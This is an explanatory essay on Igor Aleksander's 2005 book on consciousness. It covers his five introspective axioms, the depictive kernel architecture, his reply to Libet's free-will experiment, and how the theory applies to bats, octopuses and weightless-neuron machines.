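# Igor Aleksander's The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World (2005) and its kernel architecture

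## The book and its five axioms

*The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World* is a 2005 book by the engineer Igor Aleksander about what it takes for a person, an animal or a machine to be conscious. Aleksander, born in Zagreb in 1937, was Gabor Professor of Neural Systems Engineering at Imperial College London until he retired in 2002. Earlier, at Brunel University, he worked with Bruce Wilkie and John Stonham to design WISARD, one of the first stand-alone machines to recognise patterns with artificial neurons. A British company began selling it in 1984. In the book, Aleksander divides being conscious into five components that a person can notice from the inside. He calls them axioms and asks what machinery could produce each one.

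In a 2006 review titled *The World in My Mind, My Mind in the World*, after the book, Keith Harris quotes Aleksander's aim of "breaking consciousness down into simpler elements to make the concept more accessible" (p. 4). According to Harris, Aleksander opens by asserting that conscious machines are possible in theory, that people will build them, and that they will pass any test meant to refute their consciousness. Most of the book is not about robots, though, and the first chapter persuaded Mike Leggett, whose 2006 review has the same title, that Aleksander wants to understand people more than he wants to build machines. The eight chapters discuss the unconscious (Freud included), animals, visual perception and the philosophers, and Leggett thought they would suit undergraduates.

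Aleksander works with neural networks, which are collections of simple units modelled very roughly on brain cells. Each unit takes in signals and learns what to send out in response. The network's state is the pattern of units firing at a given moment. Feedback means that some of the network's outputs return to it as inputs, so a pattern can keep itself going. *Reverse Engineering the Mind*, an article Aleksander wrote for fellow engineers, gives the example of units that have learned a cat's ears, tail and whiskers. These units activate one another, so a few of the features are enough to bring back the whole cat. *Designing Conscious Systems* (Aleksander, 2009) extends this vocabulary to minds. A mental state is what an organism is conscious of now, and its mind is the organised set of all such states it could be in.

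### From a postulate to axioms

Aleksander came to the subject of consciousness unwillingly. In *Igor Aleksander*, an interview for *Philosophy Now*, he told Julian Moore that he had answered "No, that's absolute rubbish" when someone once suggested that one of his systems, which built internal representations of an outside world, could be called conscious.

By the time he wrote *The ghost in the machine* (Times Higher Education, 1994), Aleksander had changed his mind, at least about "artificial consciousness", a phrase he insisted on because he did not equate the artificial with the real. His team was experimenting with a neural machine called Magnus, and his accompanying theory had one fundamental postulate and twelve corollaries. He took the postulate from the biologist Francis Crick, who had argued that consciousness is the product of the behaviour of some of the brain's neurons. Aleksander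 applied the claim to artificial neurons and used the corollaries to deal with selfhood, will, emotion and the redness of a red boat. He thought living brains were too complicated a starting point, whereas he could display Magnus's entire inner state on a screen.

*Neuroconsciousness* (1996), published in *Neurocomputing*, is the technical version, again with twelve corollaries and a note that the series is open-ended. The popular version, *Impossible Minds*, came out the same year. In it, Aleksander told general readers that the neurons in their heads are the source of their consciousness and tried to explain how. *Models Consciousness*, a conference tutorial he gave in 2004, counts one postulate and eleven corollaries for that book. The discrepancy hardly matters, since he never meant the list to be closed. The tutorial also dates the later steps. In 2000 he published the theory of depiction,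 his term for an inner representation that takes account of where the eyes, head and body are. He introduced the axioms at a meeting in Skövde, Sweden, in 2001, and he and his colleague Barry Dunmall published them in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2003. On the tutorial's last slide, he tells the audience to look out for the book.

Aleksander reversed his approach when he moved from the postulate to the axioms. He had started with a general claim about neurons and worked towards what people say about their minds. He now starts with what being conscious is like for him and works back towards the neurons, so his argument relies a good deal on introspection.

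### Introspection as a design brief

The reversal already appears in *Can machines ever be conscious?* (Aleksander and Lanier, 1996), an exchange in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier took the opposing side. Aleksander grants that nobody can prove from the outside that anything else is conscious, whether a bat, a machine or a neighbour. So he asks instead what properties an organism must have to decide that it is itself conscious. He argues that calling an object conscious is arbitrary if it has no machinery for reaching that decision.

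The book applies this question systematically. Aleksander explains the method most plainly in *Machine consciousness* (2014), a later Robohub article for a general audience. He first tries to describe what he means when he says that he is conscious, then asks what a machine with language would need to report similar sensations. Aleksander, Mercedes Lahnstein and Rabinder Lee had given a more technical version in *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), from the April convention of AISB, a British artificial intelligence society. They first ask "What is important to me about my consciousness", then which known information-processing mechanisms are necessary to sustain the sensations in the answer. Each mechanism becomes a rule for the designer, who combines the mechanisms into one system.

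People can shut their eyes and still picture the room. Nothing is arriving from outside, so something inside must be sustaining the picture, which a network without feedback cannot do. The resulting design rule is that a machine that imagines must have feedback. The same reasoning, from a feeling to what it requires to a design rule, applies to all five axioms.

Aleksander acknowledged in the 2004 tutorial that psychologists have long shunned introspection, but replied that it is fine for developing designs. This seems right for that limited purpose, since an engineer may get an idea from anywhere, provided that the resulting machine can be built and examined. In his account for engineers, Aleksander is candid that he starts reverse engineering a mind only from his own sensation of being conscious, not from neurological or anatomical data.

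The method restricts which kinds of mechanism are acceptable. Aleksander distinguishes designers who want purposeful behaviour, whatever computation produces it, from those who ask how something like a brain could generate a detailed inner state, and he places himself in the second group. His example of the first approach is IDA, a program by Stan Franklin of Memphis University that negotiated new postings with US Navy sailors by email. IDA might hold Florida as the symbol "FL". It could propose Florida to a sailor, but it couldn't develop a description of what being there is like unless a programmer had put that in too. The axioms are about how things feel, so a bare symbol like this doesn't satisfy them.

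### The five axioms

The first axiom is presence, the feeling of being in the middle of an "out there" world. To a person looking at a face, the face seems to be out in the world where it is, not in a picture inside the head. It also seems to stay still when the person's gaze moves from the nose to an ear, even though its image on the retina shifts. Aleksander explains this experience through depiction, and the rest of his theory depends on that explanation.

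Imagination covers both memory and fiction. The AISB paper gives everyday examples. Someone who has lost their keys searches the house with a mental image of them, and on finding a different bunch feels the mismatch "almost painfully". The full image of a well-known face forms before the eyes have visited every feature. The smell of fresh bread brings back scenes from childhood. The words of a novel let readers picture places they have never seen. The Independent asked its readers to picture a blue banana with red spots, then told them that a machine of Aleksander's could put one on its screen within seconds when he asked for it in words.

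The attention axiom has the most restrictive wording of the five: "I am only conscious of that to which I attend". Attention can be involuntary, as when a sudden noise makes a person look before deciding to, or deliberate, as when a person moves to see what is hidden behind something. Aleksander applies the axiom to thought as well as to the senses, because people also select among the things they could imagine. He regards this selection as largely unconscious, with the person experiencing what is selected.

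The AISB paper illustrates planning with a pencil lying on a desk. Aleksander wants to pick it up, and the wanting takes the form of first doing it in his head, in "a kind of film show" that precedes the real movement. The Robohub article opens with a fuller example. At the end of his workday, he pictures calling his wife to suggest an Italian restaurant and imagines the taste of the gnocchi, then remembers that he has promised to look after the grandchildren that evening. The colleague at the next desk notices nothing. Planning in this sense means imagining several possible futures.

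Emotion, the fifth axiom, chooses between them. Aleksander and his co-authors give the example of a diner choosing between pizza, pasta and salad in a pizza restaurant. The thought of the pizza brings both pleasure and guilt about the diner's weight, and the feelings attached to each dish help the diner decide. On this account, some emotions, including fear and pleasure, are present from birth, while others, such as jealousy or the hurt of a rebuke, develop with experience. Aleksander treats emotions as aids to survival, not lapses of reason, and expects a conscious machine to need something that plays the same part. In Velcro City's *Conscious Machines*, an interview after the book appeared, he said that a robot driver should be scared of great heights, "to the right degree", so that it doesn't drive over cliffs.

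### Necessary, but not claimed to be sufficient

In the AISB paper, Aleksander uses "axiom" to mean a starting point for design that a person inwardly feels to be fundamental, not the first line of a logical proof. In his article for engineers, he defines it more briefly as "intuited but not proven". He justifies the axioms differently in the 2014 Robohub article, saying that people commonly feel these things and largely agree on them. One person's introspection can supply an intuition, but whether other people share it is an empirical question, and he offers no survey.

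Aleksander claims only that the five axioms are necessary for consciousness, meaning that nothing can be conscious without meeting them all. He does not claim that they are sufficient, which would mean that anything meeting them is conscious. In the AISB paper, he and his co-authors invite other researchers to add to the list, and he had told the 2004 audience that a sufficient set might be very large and might depend on who is investigating. This is compatible with his position in the 1996 exchange with Lanier, where he rejected the idea that neural mechanisms are necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. He was then defending neural mechanisms in general against the charge that something non-scientific is missing. The later disclaimer concerns five particular mechanisms, and he does not say that these are all there are.

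Even the claim that all five features are necessary for consciousness goes beyond what Aleksander could learn from introspection. He may find all five in his own waking life, but that doesn't show that a creature lacking one of them would experience nothing. If an animal saw a world around it but never planned anything, he would have to deny that it was conscious or weaken the axiom. In the article for engineers, he claims only that the list is necessary "for a modelling study", which is much easier to defend. David Gamez (2008), in a doctoral thesis on conscious machines, proposes testing the stronger claim by finding people who lack one or more of the features and asking them about their experience.

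Ron Chrisley, Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, who opened the 2005 AISB symposium, nevertheless reported that many researchers in machine consciousness found the axioms helpful in guiding their work. Clowes and Seth (2023), in *Axioms, properties and criteria*, argue that artificial consciousness is best pursued as a way of developing theories rather than as an axiom-driven project to build a conscious artefact.

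### How the wording moved

Aleksander never settled on one wording for the axioms. The table shows one version from before the book and one from after it, alongside Harris's summary of the book and the 2014 list.

| | Aleksander, 2004 tutorial | Harris on the 2005 book | Aleksander, 2009 paper | Robohub, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I am in the middle of an "out there" world | We are each a single entity in an outside reality that we have internalised | I feel centred in an out-there world | A feeling of presence in an external world |
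| 2 | I can recall and imagine worlds | We continue as one self across time | I can remember past experience and imagine fictitious experience | Remembering accurately, or imagining what has not happened |
| 3 | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Consciousness selects features of self and non-self | I am conscious only of what I attend to | Deciding where to direct my focus |
| 4 | I imagine doing future things | A primary function of the sense of self is to decide what to do next | I can select what I want and act to get it | Knowing my future options |
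| 5 | My emotions affect my decisions and are affected by them | Emotions seem inseparable from consciousness of self | I can evaluate planned actions by previous experience | Deciding what actions to take |

Harris's column differs from the others in mentioning the self in every row. In the tutorial, Aleksander had treated the self as a corollary that emerges once the other ingredients combine and the organism starts producing descriptions that begin with "I". Harris may have been paraphrasing freely, but Leggett, who turns the axioms into questions, also asks at this point what makes us "entities in time", with a remembered past and an imaginable future. Two reviewers are unlikely to have made this connection independently, so the book probably did tie memory to personal continuity more closely than the papers do.

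Gamez notes that Aleksander and Dunmall used the name "planning" in 2003, and that by 2007 Aleksander preferred "volition", to distinguish the axiom from the rule-based planning of conventional artificial intelligence. The attention axiom changed in substance. In one version, one is conscious only of what one attends to, which is a limit on consciousness that a psychologist could try to refute. The other version is weaker. It includes only an ability to decide where to focus, and leaves open whether one can be conscious of anything unattended.

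The largest change is to emotion. The 2004 axiom explicitly mentions emotions. The 2009 version keeps the heading "Emotion", but the sentence under it describes evaluating plans in the light of experience. The 2014 list drops the word and in effect spreads planning over the last two items. Aleksander was still interested in emotion, and in the same Robohub article he says that a Mars rover's "emotional preferences" between paths would be hard to produce without consciousness. But the new fifth item, deciding what action to take, is much easier for a machine to meet. A chess program does this at every move, and we don't have to suppose that it feels anything.

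## Depiction and the kernel architecture

Aleksander's first axiom, presence, is hard to explain from the eye's input. A person sees fine detail only with the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, and so takes in a face by looking at one feature after another. Each eye movement puts a different feature on that same area, so a brain that kept only the latest image would lose the image of the nose when the person looked at the ear.

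Depiction is Aleksander's answer. A depictive network contains neurons that respond to a very small event in the world, such as a spot of light, but only when the event is in a particular place. The network gets the place from signals about the muscles that move the eyes, head and body. In his 2004 tutorial, Aleksander uses "locking" for this combination of a "what" signal from the senses and a "where" signal from the muscles. He requires the responses of the locked neurons to combine in the same way that small events make up larger ones in the world. An inner state is depictive if it consists of such responses.

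### From the nose to the ear

In *Designing Conscious Systems*, Aleksander applies the idea to a face. The eye starts on the nose, at a position he labels (0,0), and the network stores the nose in a neural area with the same index. Then the gaze shifts to the ear, at (1,0) in arbitrary units. The ear now falls on the part of the retina where the nose was, but the eye muscles have moved, so the network stores it in a different area, indexed (1,0). The nose remains stored at (0,0). After a few movements, the inner state contains more of the face than the fovea can cover at once.

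In the example, if the scene is flat and the head is still, a feature's position in the world equals gaze direction plus its position on the retina. While the eye is on the nose, the ear lies one unit to the side of the fovea, so its index is (0,0) + (1,0) = (1,0). Once the eye has moved to the ear, the sum is (1,0) + (0,0), which is also (1,0). On Aleksander's account, the ear doesn't seem to jump because its index stays the same. He holds that head movements take the network from one state to a related one, whereas eye movements fill in more of the current state.

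An ordinary stored image lacks this index. A camera panning across a face produces a series of frames that record only what fell on the sensor. An editor can stitch the frames together by matching their edges, but they do not record how the camera moved. A depictive network uses the movement when it stores the input.

The index could also explain how people see one red ball rolling when the brain processes colour, motion and shape in different areas. In *The Informational Mind and the Information Integration Theory of Consciousness*, a review of a later book by Aleksander and Helen Morton, Gamez explains that muscular signals could tie these areas' separate responses to a single region of space. He also warns that a designer can't make a state depictive just by connecting it to a layer of neurons labelled "motor data". He wants a mathematical measure of depiction, because without one the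 experimenter has to judge whether a state is depictive.

Movement is just as important in the sensorimotor account of vision, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë published in 2001. Aleksander's tutorial slide has Noë's name next to the word "depictive". But in *Modeling Consciousness in Virtual Computational Machines*, Aleksander (2007) describes their account as having "little need for internal representation", since the viewer can consult the world itself. On this view, a person looking at a nose need not store the ear anywhere, because they have mastered the movements that will bring it back into view.

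That theory is simple while the face is there to look at. When the person shuts their eyes and pictures the face, they have nothing to consult, so a theory that relies on the world instead of inner representations needs another explanation. Aleksander's theory already includes a stored depiction of the ear. His second axiom, imagination, therefore commits him to inner representation, which the first axiom alone might not.

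### Neurons that respond to gaze

As evidence for locked neurons, Aleksander's tutorial lists thirteen studies of animal brains, covering areas from the primary visual cortex to the parietal lobe, in which cells responded to gaze direction, viewing distance, neck or arm position, or attention. Later recordings are consistent with the general claim. In *Reaching activity in parietal area V6A of macaque* (2008), two monkeys reached for a target in front of them while looking in different directions, in darkness so that seeing the arm could not affect the result. Gaze direction changed the activity of about half the cells while the monkeys held their gaze. Hadjidimitrakis, Breveglieri and colleagues (2011), in *Fix Your Eyes in the Space You Could Reach*, found cells in the same area that were sensitive to the target's depth as well as its direction.

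"Locked" is too strong for many of these cells. *A Modeling Study of the Emergence of Eye Position Gain Fields* (2020) describes early experiments by Andersen and Mountcastle, who flashed lights at monkeys and recorded from a parietal area. Eye position changed the responses of 61% of the neurons in one task and 10% in another. In the first task, responses became three times stronger when the eye moved 20 degrees towards a cell's preferred position. So gaze alters how strongly a cell responds to something on its part of the retina. A moderate response could come from a well-placed light and an unfavourable gaze, or from the reverse, and only comparing many cells could show which. Area (1,0) in the face example would therefore have to be spread over a population of cells.

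Area V6A also helps to guide the arm. A monkey needs to know where a piece of fruit is to grasp it, whether or not the monkey feels surrounded by a world. The recordings support locking as a brain mechanism, but its connection with the feeling of presence still rests on Aleksander's introspection.

### The four modules

The kernel architecture is Aleksander's minimal design for joining the mechanisms. In *Progress in machine consciousness*, Gamez (2008) attributes it to the 2005 book and lists the same four modules as the 2005 AISB paper. The notation and numbers below come from the AISB paper.

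The perception module, P, depicts current sensory input, and bodily signals such as pain and hunger can influence it. Recall, imagination and planning take place in the memory module, M. Each state of M is a triple (α, ρ, ε), where α is a remembered action, ρ is its result and ε is the emotion that went with the result. For example, α might be eating a pizza, ρ its taste, and ε the pleasure and guilt that followed.

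M depends on re-entry, Aleksander's name for feedback inside a network. Re-entry can hold a pattern steady or carry the network through a learned sequence of patterns. For example, a child who learns by trial and error to pick things up acquires a chain of visual, tactile and muscular states, and can later run through the chain without moving. Aleksander and his co-authors see very little technical difference between holding a pattern and running through a sequence, so they add no new machinery for planning.

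The emotion module, E, takes the emotions in M's current state and returns their total strength, or wantedness. If this reaches a threshold, E sends a signal, z, to M and to the action module, A. In M, the signal stops the succession of imagined actions and holds the current one, which A turns into commands to the muscles.

| Axiom | Mechanism | Place in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Neurons locked to muscular signals | P |
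| Imagination | Re-entry that sustains a depiction without input | M |
| Attention | Movements that select input, and internal movement signals that select what to imagine | No module of its own |
| Planning | Re-entry that replays learned sequences | M, with A carrying out the result |
| Emotion | Evaluation of imagined results | E, through z |

Attention is the exception, as the kernel has no component that decides where to look next, and a designer would have to supply one. In the AISB paper, Aleksander and his co-authors leave out the details of attention, noting only that the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, drives most eye movements. The 2004 tutorial suggests that, for inward attention, the brain could generate the muscular signals for looking somewhere without moving the eyes, and so call up the part of a stored depiction indexed by those signals.

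### Choosing from a menu

The AISB paper gives numerical values for the diner's choice between pizza, pasta and salad. The dishes appear in M one at a time, each with its remembered taste and emotions. Pizza gives the most pleasure, and salad is the only dish that brings no guilt. E adds each dish's values for pleasure and guilt.

Wantedness alone can't produce a decision here, because the authors set the threshold at 7 and no dish scores more than 3. The rest has to come from a random process in E. They simulated it with ten untrained neurons, each on or off by chance, and counted how many were on. A count of 5 is the most likely, at 24.6%, while 0 and 10 each occur about once in a thousand times.

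| Dish | Pleasure | Lack of guilt | Wantedness | Random score needed | Chance of deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 or more | 82.8% |
| Pasta | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 or more | 62.3% |
| Salad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 or more | 62.3% |

Each percentage is the chance that the diner chooses a dish while thinking of it. Aleksander and his co-authors imagine 99 diners, with 33 thinking of each dish. On the first pass, about 28 choose pizza, 20 choose pasta and 20 choose salad, and the rest consider another dish.

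They stop there, and the following figures are not theirs. If each dish is equally likely to come to mind on every pass, and the diner carries on until z fires, pizza's share of the final orders is 82.8 / (82.8 + 62.3 + 62.3), or about 40%, and a decision takes 1.4 passes on average. If the threshold is 10, pizza needs a random score of at least 7 (a 17.2% chance), and the other two need at least 8 (a 5.5% chance). Pizza is then chosen about 61% of the time, but a decision takes 10.7 passes on average.

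Aleksander and his co-authors compare the threshold to a mood. A hungry, relaxed diner has a low threshold and decides quickly, while an anxious, picky diner has a high one and agonises. They don't mention that the longer calculation also gets the picky diner the favourite dish more often. At a threshold of 2, diners would take whatever came to mind first. Even at 7, they would choose pizza only slightly more often than the 33% expected from a blind pick, although they want it 50% more than either alternative.

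These numbers are arbitrary, and the authors stress that they don't suppose human brains contain this precise machinery. The example does show, as they intended, that a mechanism could settle conflicting feelings.

### Why the diner notices only part of this

According to the AISB paper, people experience only what their brains depict. P depicts the world directly, and M depicts it indirectly by remembering states of P. Aleksander and his co-authors don't count E or A as depictive. The diner is therefore conscious of the dishes, the imagined tastes and the feelings that come with them, but not of the adding up or the random score. When z holds M on the pizza, the diner notices that the options have stopped changing. The paper identifies this freezing with the experience of making up one's mind.

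The emotion module, E, can be unconscious because the kernel has emotion in two places. The remembered pleasure or guilt belongs to the state of M, where the diner feels it, and E only measures its strength. Fear and pain can also reach the depictive areas as bodily sensations.

Guilt is harder to explain as depiction, because depiction requires neurons that respond to position, and guilt about one's weight has no location. Aleksander can reply that the guilt is part of a larger state that also depicts a pizza, but then something could be conscious because it belongs to a depictive state, without being depictive itself. Whether depiction explains experience at all is a further dispute, which depends on his claim that sensation and neural activity are identical.

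### Libet's experiment

Aleksander and his co-authors built the example partly to answer a famous argument against free will. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (1983), Libet, Gleason and colleagues asked students to flex their right fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, while watching a spot of light that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow voltage change that precedes voluntary movements.

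On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. When they had done no planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before that. Their brains seemed to have started on the movement before the students knew they wanted to make it.

The psychologist Daniel Wegner built a theory on this in a 2002 book. As Aleksander and his co-authors describe it, an unconscious event in the brain causes the feeling of wanting and, a little later, the action. People notice the wanting first and mistake it for the cause of the action. Wegner compared this to believing that traffic lights turn green because the driver wills them to.

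Aleksander and his co-authors reply that the students had already decided what to do, but not when. In the kernel's terms, M is already depicting the movement. With no emotions to weigh, E has only its random process, which reaches the threshold of 7 unaided on 17.2% of passes. When it does, E sends out z, which they identify with the readiness potential. M freezes perhaps half a second later, the student notices and reads the clock, and the movement follows. They conclude that the will need not be an illusion, because a conscious wish to move started the process.

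Their point about the earlier wish is good, and others have made it since. According to *The performance of mind* (2026), participants in Libet's experiment consciously intended to move before the readiness potential began, and only their awareness of the exact timing came late.

But Wegner's argument concerns the wanting that people feel just before they act. In the kernel, z goes to both M and A, so one unconscious event produces the felt decision and releases the action, much as Wegner proposed. One difference from the traffic lights is that A carries out the action that z is holding in M, so the conscious state determines which movement occurs, though not when. The AISB paper says that people feel free because they know they will have options and remember choosing differently in similar circumstances, but it allows that the choice may still be predetermined. Wegner could accept most of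 this, since he did not deny that people feel free.

### How well the model fits

Aleksander and his co-authors fitted the kernel to the half-second delay, a finding they already knew, rather than deriving the delay from the model. The design of M doesn't fix how long M takes to freeze after z arrives, so they could have accommodated a delay of fifty milliseconds or two seconds just as easily.

They are also inconsistent about the finding. In their abstract, the readiness potential starts about 350 milliseconds before the conscious wish, but in the main text it starts "half to three-quarters of a second" before. The original paper by Libet and colleagues supports the first figure for unplanned movements. When the students reported some planning, the gap was about 800 milliseconds, or 500 by another way of measuring the start of the potential. The longer figure in the AISB paper is closer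 to these, although the movement discussed there is made at an arbitrary moment. The reported times are also inexact, since the students placed a light pulse to the skin about 50 milliseconds too early on average.

Aleksander and his co-authors call the readiness potential "emotional in nature", which is odd because they treat it as a random score and explain the task by its lack of emotion. If z is the readiness potential, it should also appear before someone chooses a pizza, because every decision in the kernel requires z. Libet's experiment can't test this because the movements he studied were arbitrary.

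Later research has supported the random process more than this identification. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, treats the readiness potential as the trace of random fluctuations in brain activity that eventually cross a threshold. Researchers align many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity that came before it. Activity at one instant resembles activity just before it, so the average climbs gradually towards the crossing, even if nothing in particular happened when the climb began. *Probing for intentions* (2025) contrasts this account with the older view that the potential marks the start of preparation or an unconscious decision, and describes the question as still contested.

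Aleksander's kernel already had a random process and a threshold in 2005. But his calculation treats each random score as independent of the last, and averaging such scores backwards in time would give a sudden spike instead of a slow climb. On the newer account, the readiness potential corresponds to the fluctuating score, and z to the threshold crossing at the end. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* (2018) reports an estimate that the decision comes about 150 milliseconds before the movement, near when participants first report being aware of it. If that is correct, Aleksander has hardly any delay to explain between z and the freezing of M.

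## How the axioms apply to animals and machines

Aleksander derived the kernel from his own experience, but he meant it to apply to animals and machines too. Neither an octopus nor a robot can tell him whether it feels that it is in the middle of an "out there" world, so he looks for the mechanisms he thinks such a feeling requires.

### What a bat's brain would have to do

In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat. Bats perceive much of the world by sonar, which people lack, and Nagel argued that an objective account of a bat leaves out what its experience is like for the bat. Near the end of his 2004 tutorial, Aleksander agrees that nobody can answer Nagel's question. He asks instead what a bat's brain must do for the bat to know what being a bat is like, a question he thinks he can answer.

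The theory of depiction suggests part of an answer. A bat can tell how far away a moth is from the delay of the echo; a delay of 10 milliseconds means about 1.7 metres. But its ears give the moth's direction only relative to its head. If a hovering moth is straight ahead and the bat turns its head 30 degrees to the left, the echo arrives from 30 degrees to the right. To depict the moth as staying where it is, the bat's brain has to combine the angle of the echo with the angle of the head, much as the network in the face example adds gaze direction to position on the retina. A physiologist could look for neurons that do this without knowing what sonar feels like.

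Nagel could accept all of this. In a passage quoted in Logos Con Carne's *Like Being a Dog* (2021), he says he is not asking whether we can know what a bat's experience is like. He argues that nobody can even conceive of that experience without taking up the bat's point of view, at least roughly, whereas anyone can understand a diagram of the bat's neurons without doing so. Aleksander concedes the point about knowing, which Nagel wasn't pressing, and doesn't address the point about conceiving. This omission matters little for a design method, but it matters more for Aleksander's claim that sensations are neural activity.

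*Animal Consciousness*, by Allen-Hermanson, separates the question of which animals are sentient from that of what their experience is like. Aleksander's theory bears on the first question, but it can only rule sentience out, because he calls the axioms necessary and not sufficient. On his theory, a bat with no depictive neurons would be unconscious, but a bat with all five mechanisms might or might not be conscious.

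In his doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines* (2008), Gamez suggests an animal experiment. The theory predicts that a monkey would lose depiction if a lesion cut the link between its motor signals and its sensory input. That loss would be hard to measure. The monkey would probably reach badly for fruit, but we would expect that even if the link only guides the arm, and the monkey can't report whether the world still seems to be out there.

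### The octopus, the vampire bat and the pigeon

Leggett quotes three of the book's headings, "the altruistic vampire bat", "the clock watching pigeon" and "the octopus with a stomach ache", but does not retell the cases. The publisher's description of the 2013 edition mentions the octopus only in passing. Neither explains which axiom Aleksander meant each animal to test.

Two of the headings refer to well-known behaviour. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for roost-mates that have failed to feed. When a pigeon gets food for its first peck after a fixed interval, it pecks faster as the end of the interval approaches. In the kernel's terms, the pigeon's timing seems closest to planning and the octopus's ache to emotion. The bat's sharing could fall under emotion if the bat responds to a feeling, or under planning if it expects a return. These classifications are guesses, not reports of Aleksander's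 argument. An animal might also do any of these things without the corresponding axiom. An internal timer could drive the pigeon's pecking even if the pigeon never pictured the grain.

Leggett complains that this tour of animal cognition "skates uncomfortably close to the anthropomorphic". He doesn't say which passages he means, but the headings alone make the worry reasonable, since "altruistic" and "clock watching" describe the animals by human motives and habits. Aleksander's method adds to the risk because he drew up the list of features by examining himself. For example, according to Gamez's thesis, Aleksander ranks vision as the most depictive sense, followed by touch and hearing, with smell and taste hardly depictive at all. That order may be right for people, but there's no reason to expect it in a bat or a dog. His defence would be that he asks about mechanisms, which a researcher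 can look for in an animal's brain, not about how human its behaviour appears.

The octopus is the hardest of the three cases because it is a mollusc, with a nervous system very different from a mammal's. For mammals, including bats, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* reports wide agreement that at least healthy adults are conscious. The evidence that octopuses feel pain has grown considerably since 2005. In *Behavioral and Neurophysiological Evidence Suggests Affective Pain Experience in Octopus* (2021), Robyn Crook injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each animal. The octopuses tended the wound with their beaks and avoided the chamber they had been in after the injection, even though they had preferred it before. Injured octopuses also came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, while uninjured octopuses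 did not. In the same year, Jonathan Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the British government and judged it very strong for octopuses.

Crook's results fit the emotion axiom fairly well. The octopuses chose between chambers based on what had happened to them there, which is close to Aleksander's 2009 wording about evaluating actions by previous experience. But simple association could produce the same choice without the animal imagining either chamber. Crook injured the skin of an arm, so the experiment is not direct evidence about a stomach ache. It also doesn't test presence, because an octopus could suffer without neurons locked to the position of its eyes and body. If an octopus did suffer without such neurons, Aleksander would have to give up the claim that presence is necessary.

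### Does an animal need thoughts about its own mind?

Leggett also brings up the philosopher David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory in connection with the animals. According to this theory, a mental state is conscious only if its owner has a thought about being in that state. A distracted driver may see a red light and brake, but the seeing isn't conscious unless the driver also thinks something like "I am seeing a red light". Leggett, however, concludes from the theory that consciousness depends on needs that change as animals evolve.

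Higher-order theories of consciousness could exclude many animals. If an octopus has no concept of pain, it can't think that it is in pain, so its pain would not be conscious. Peter Carruthers at one time drew this kind of conclusion about most animals. Other defenders of higher-order theories, including Rocco Gennaro, reply that the thoughts required can be much simpler. In *Consciousness*, a reference chapter on animals, Gennaro emphasises how much many animals share with humans in behaviour, neurophysiology and genetics, but grants that some experiments are hard to interpret.

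Aleksander's kernel doesn't require a higher-order thought to represent that the perception module is depicting a world, which makes it easier for an animal to qualify as conscious. His question about the bat is more demanding, because he asks what would let the bat *know* what being a bat is like. In the 1996 exchange with Lanier, he had asked what an organism needs in order to decide that it is conscious. An animal could have a depictive brain and never decide this. If consciousness requires such knowing or deciding, the five mechanisms are incomplete; otherwise, he has phrased the question too strongly.

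### Neurons with lookup tables

For machines, Aleksander can build the mechanism and inspect it. His simulations use weightless neurons. An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the results. A weightless neuron uses a lookup table instead. In Aleksander's 2009 definition, every entry in the table starts as "u", which makes the neuron output 0 or 1 at random. Training replaces u with a 0 or a 1 for particular input patterns. If later training contradicts an entry, it goes back to u.

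Suppose a trainer teaches a neuron with four inputs to output 0 for the pattern 0000 and 1 for 1111. This training covers only two of the 16 possible patterns. For any other pattern, the neuron gives the output of whichever trained pattern differs from it in the fewest inputs. The pattern 1110 differs from 1111 in one place and from 0000 in three, so the neuron outputs 1. The pattern 1100 differs from both in two places, so the neuron outputs 0 or 1 at random. Across all 16 patterns, it outputs 0 for five, 1 for five and a random value for six.

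In iconic training, the picture itself supplies the target outputs. Each neuron takes its inputs from randomly chosen points in the picture and learns to reproduce the value of one point, which it receives as a teaching signal during training. The neurons' outputs together reproduce the picture, or a sample of it, so a programmer doesn't have to choose a code for "cat". If the neurons also take inputs from one another, the network can retain the picture after the original is removed.

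A rough calculation, which is not Aleksander's, shows why. If a neuron has 144 inputs from the outside picture and 144 from the network's own state, and random dots replace the outside picture, about 72 of the outside inputs will differ from what the neuron learned, but all the internal inputs will still match. An unrelated picture from training would differ from the current inputs in about 72 outside inputs and 72 internal ones. The current inputs are therefore closer to the correct picture (about 72 differences) than to the unrelated one (about 144), so the neuron still gives the right output. The margin is smaller if the network has learned pictures that resemble each other.

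Aleksander's group built such networks with the Neural Representation Modeller, software designed by Barry Dunmall. Aleksander calls it a "meccano" for modelling brain regions, and Gamez notes that it used to be called Magnus, the name of the machine Aleksander described in 1994. In his 2007 paper, Aleksander treats the on-screen display of a network's state as an explicit view of the machine's "virtual mental state".

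### Which axioms the machines covered

The 2004 tutorial lists the group's earlier work and the axioms that each piece covers.

| Year | Work | Presence | Imagination | Attention | Planning | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Imagining colour and shape | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1999 | Perceiving and recognising faces through eye movements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2000 | Theory of depiction | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
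| 2001 | Planning and stacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2002 | Mobile robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | No |
| 2003 | Visual deficits in Parkinson's disease | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The robot depicted the world from its own point of view and could recall things it was no longer attending to. It attended to a colour of interest, decided what it wanted and went to get it. Aleksander credits it with all four axioms in his list of past work, but on a later slide he gives it only half of the planning axiom. He doesn't explain why, but presumably the robot pursued what it wanted without first imagining alternative futures, which is the other part of that axiom.

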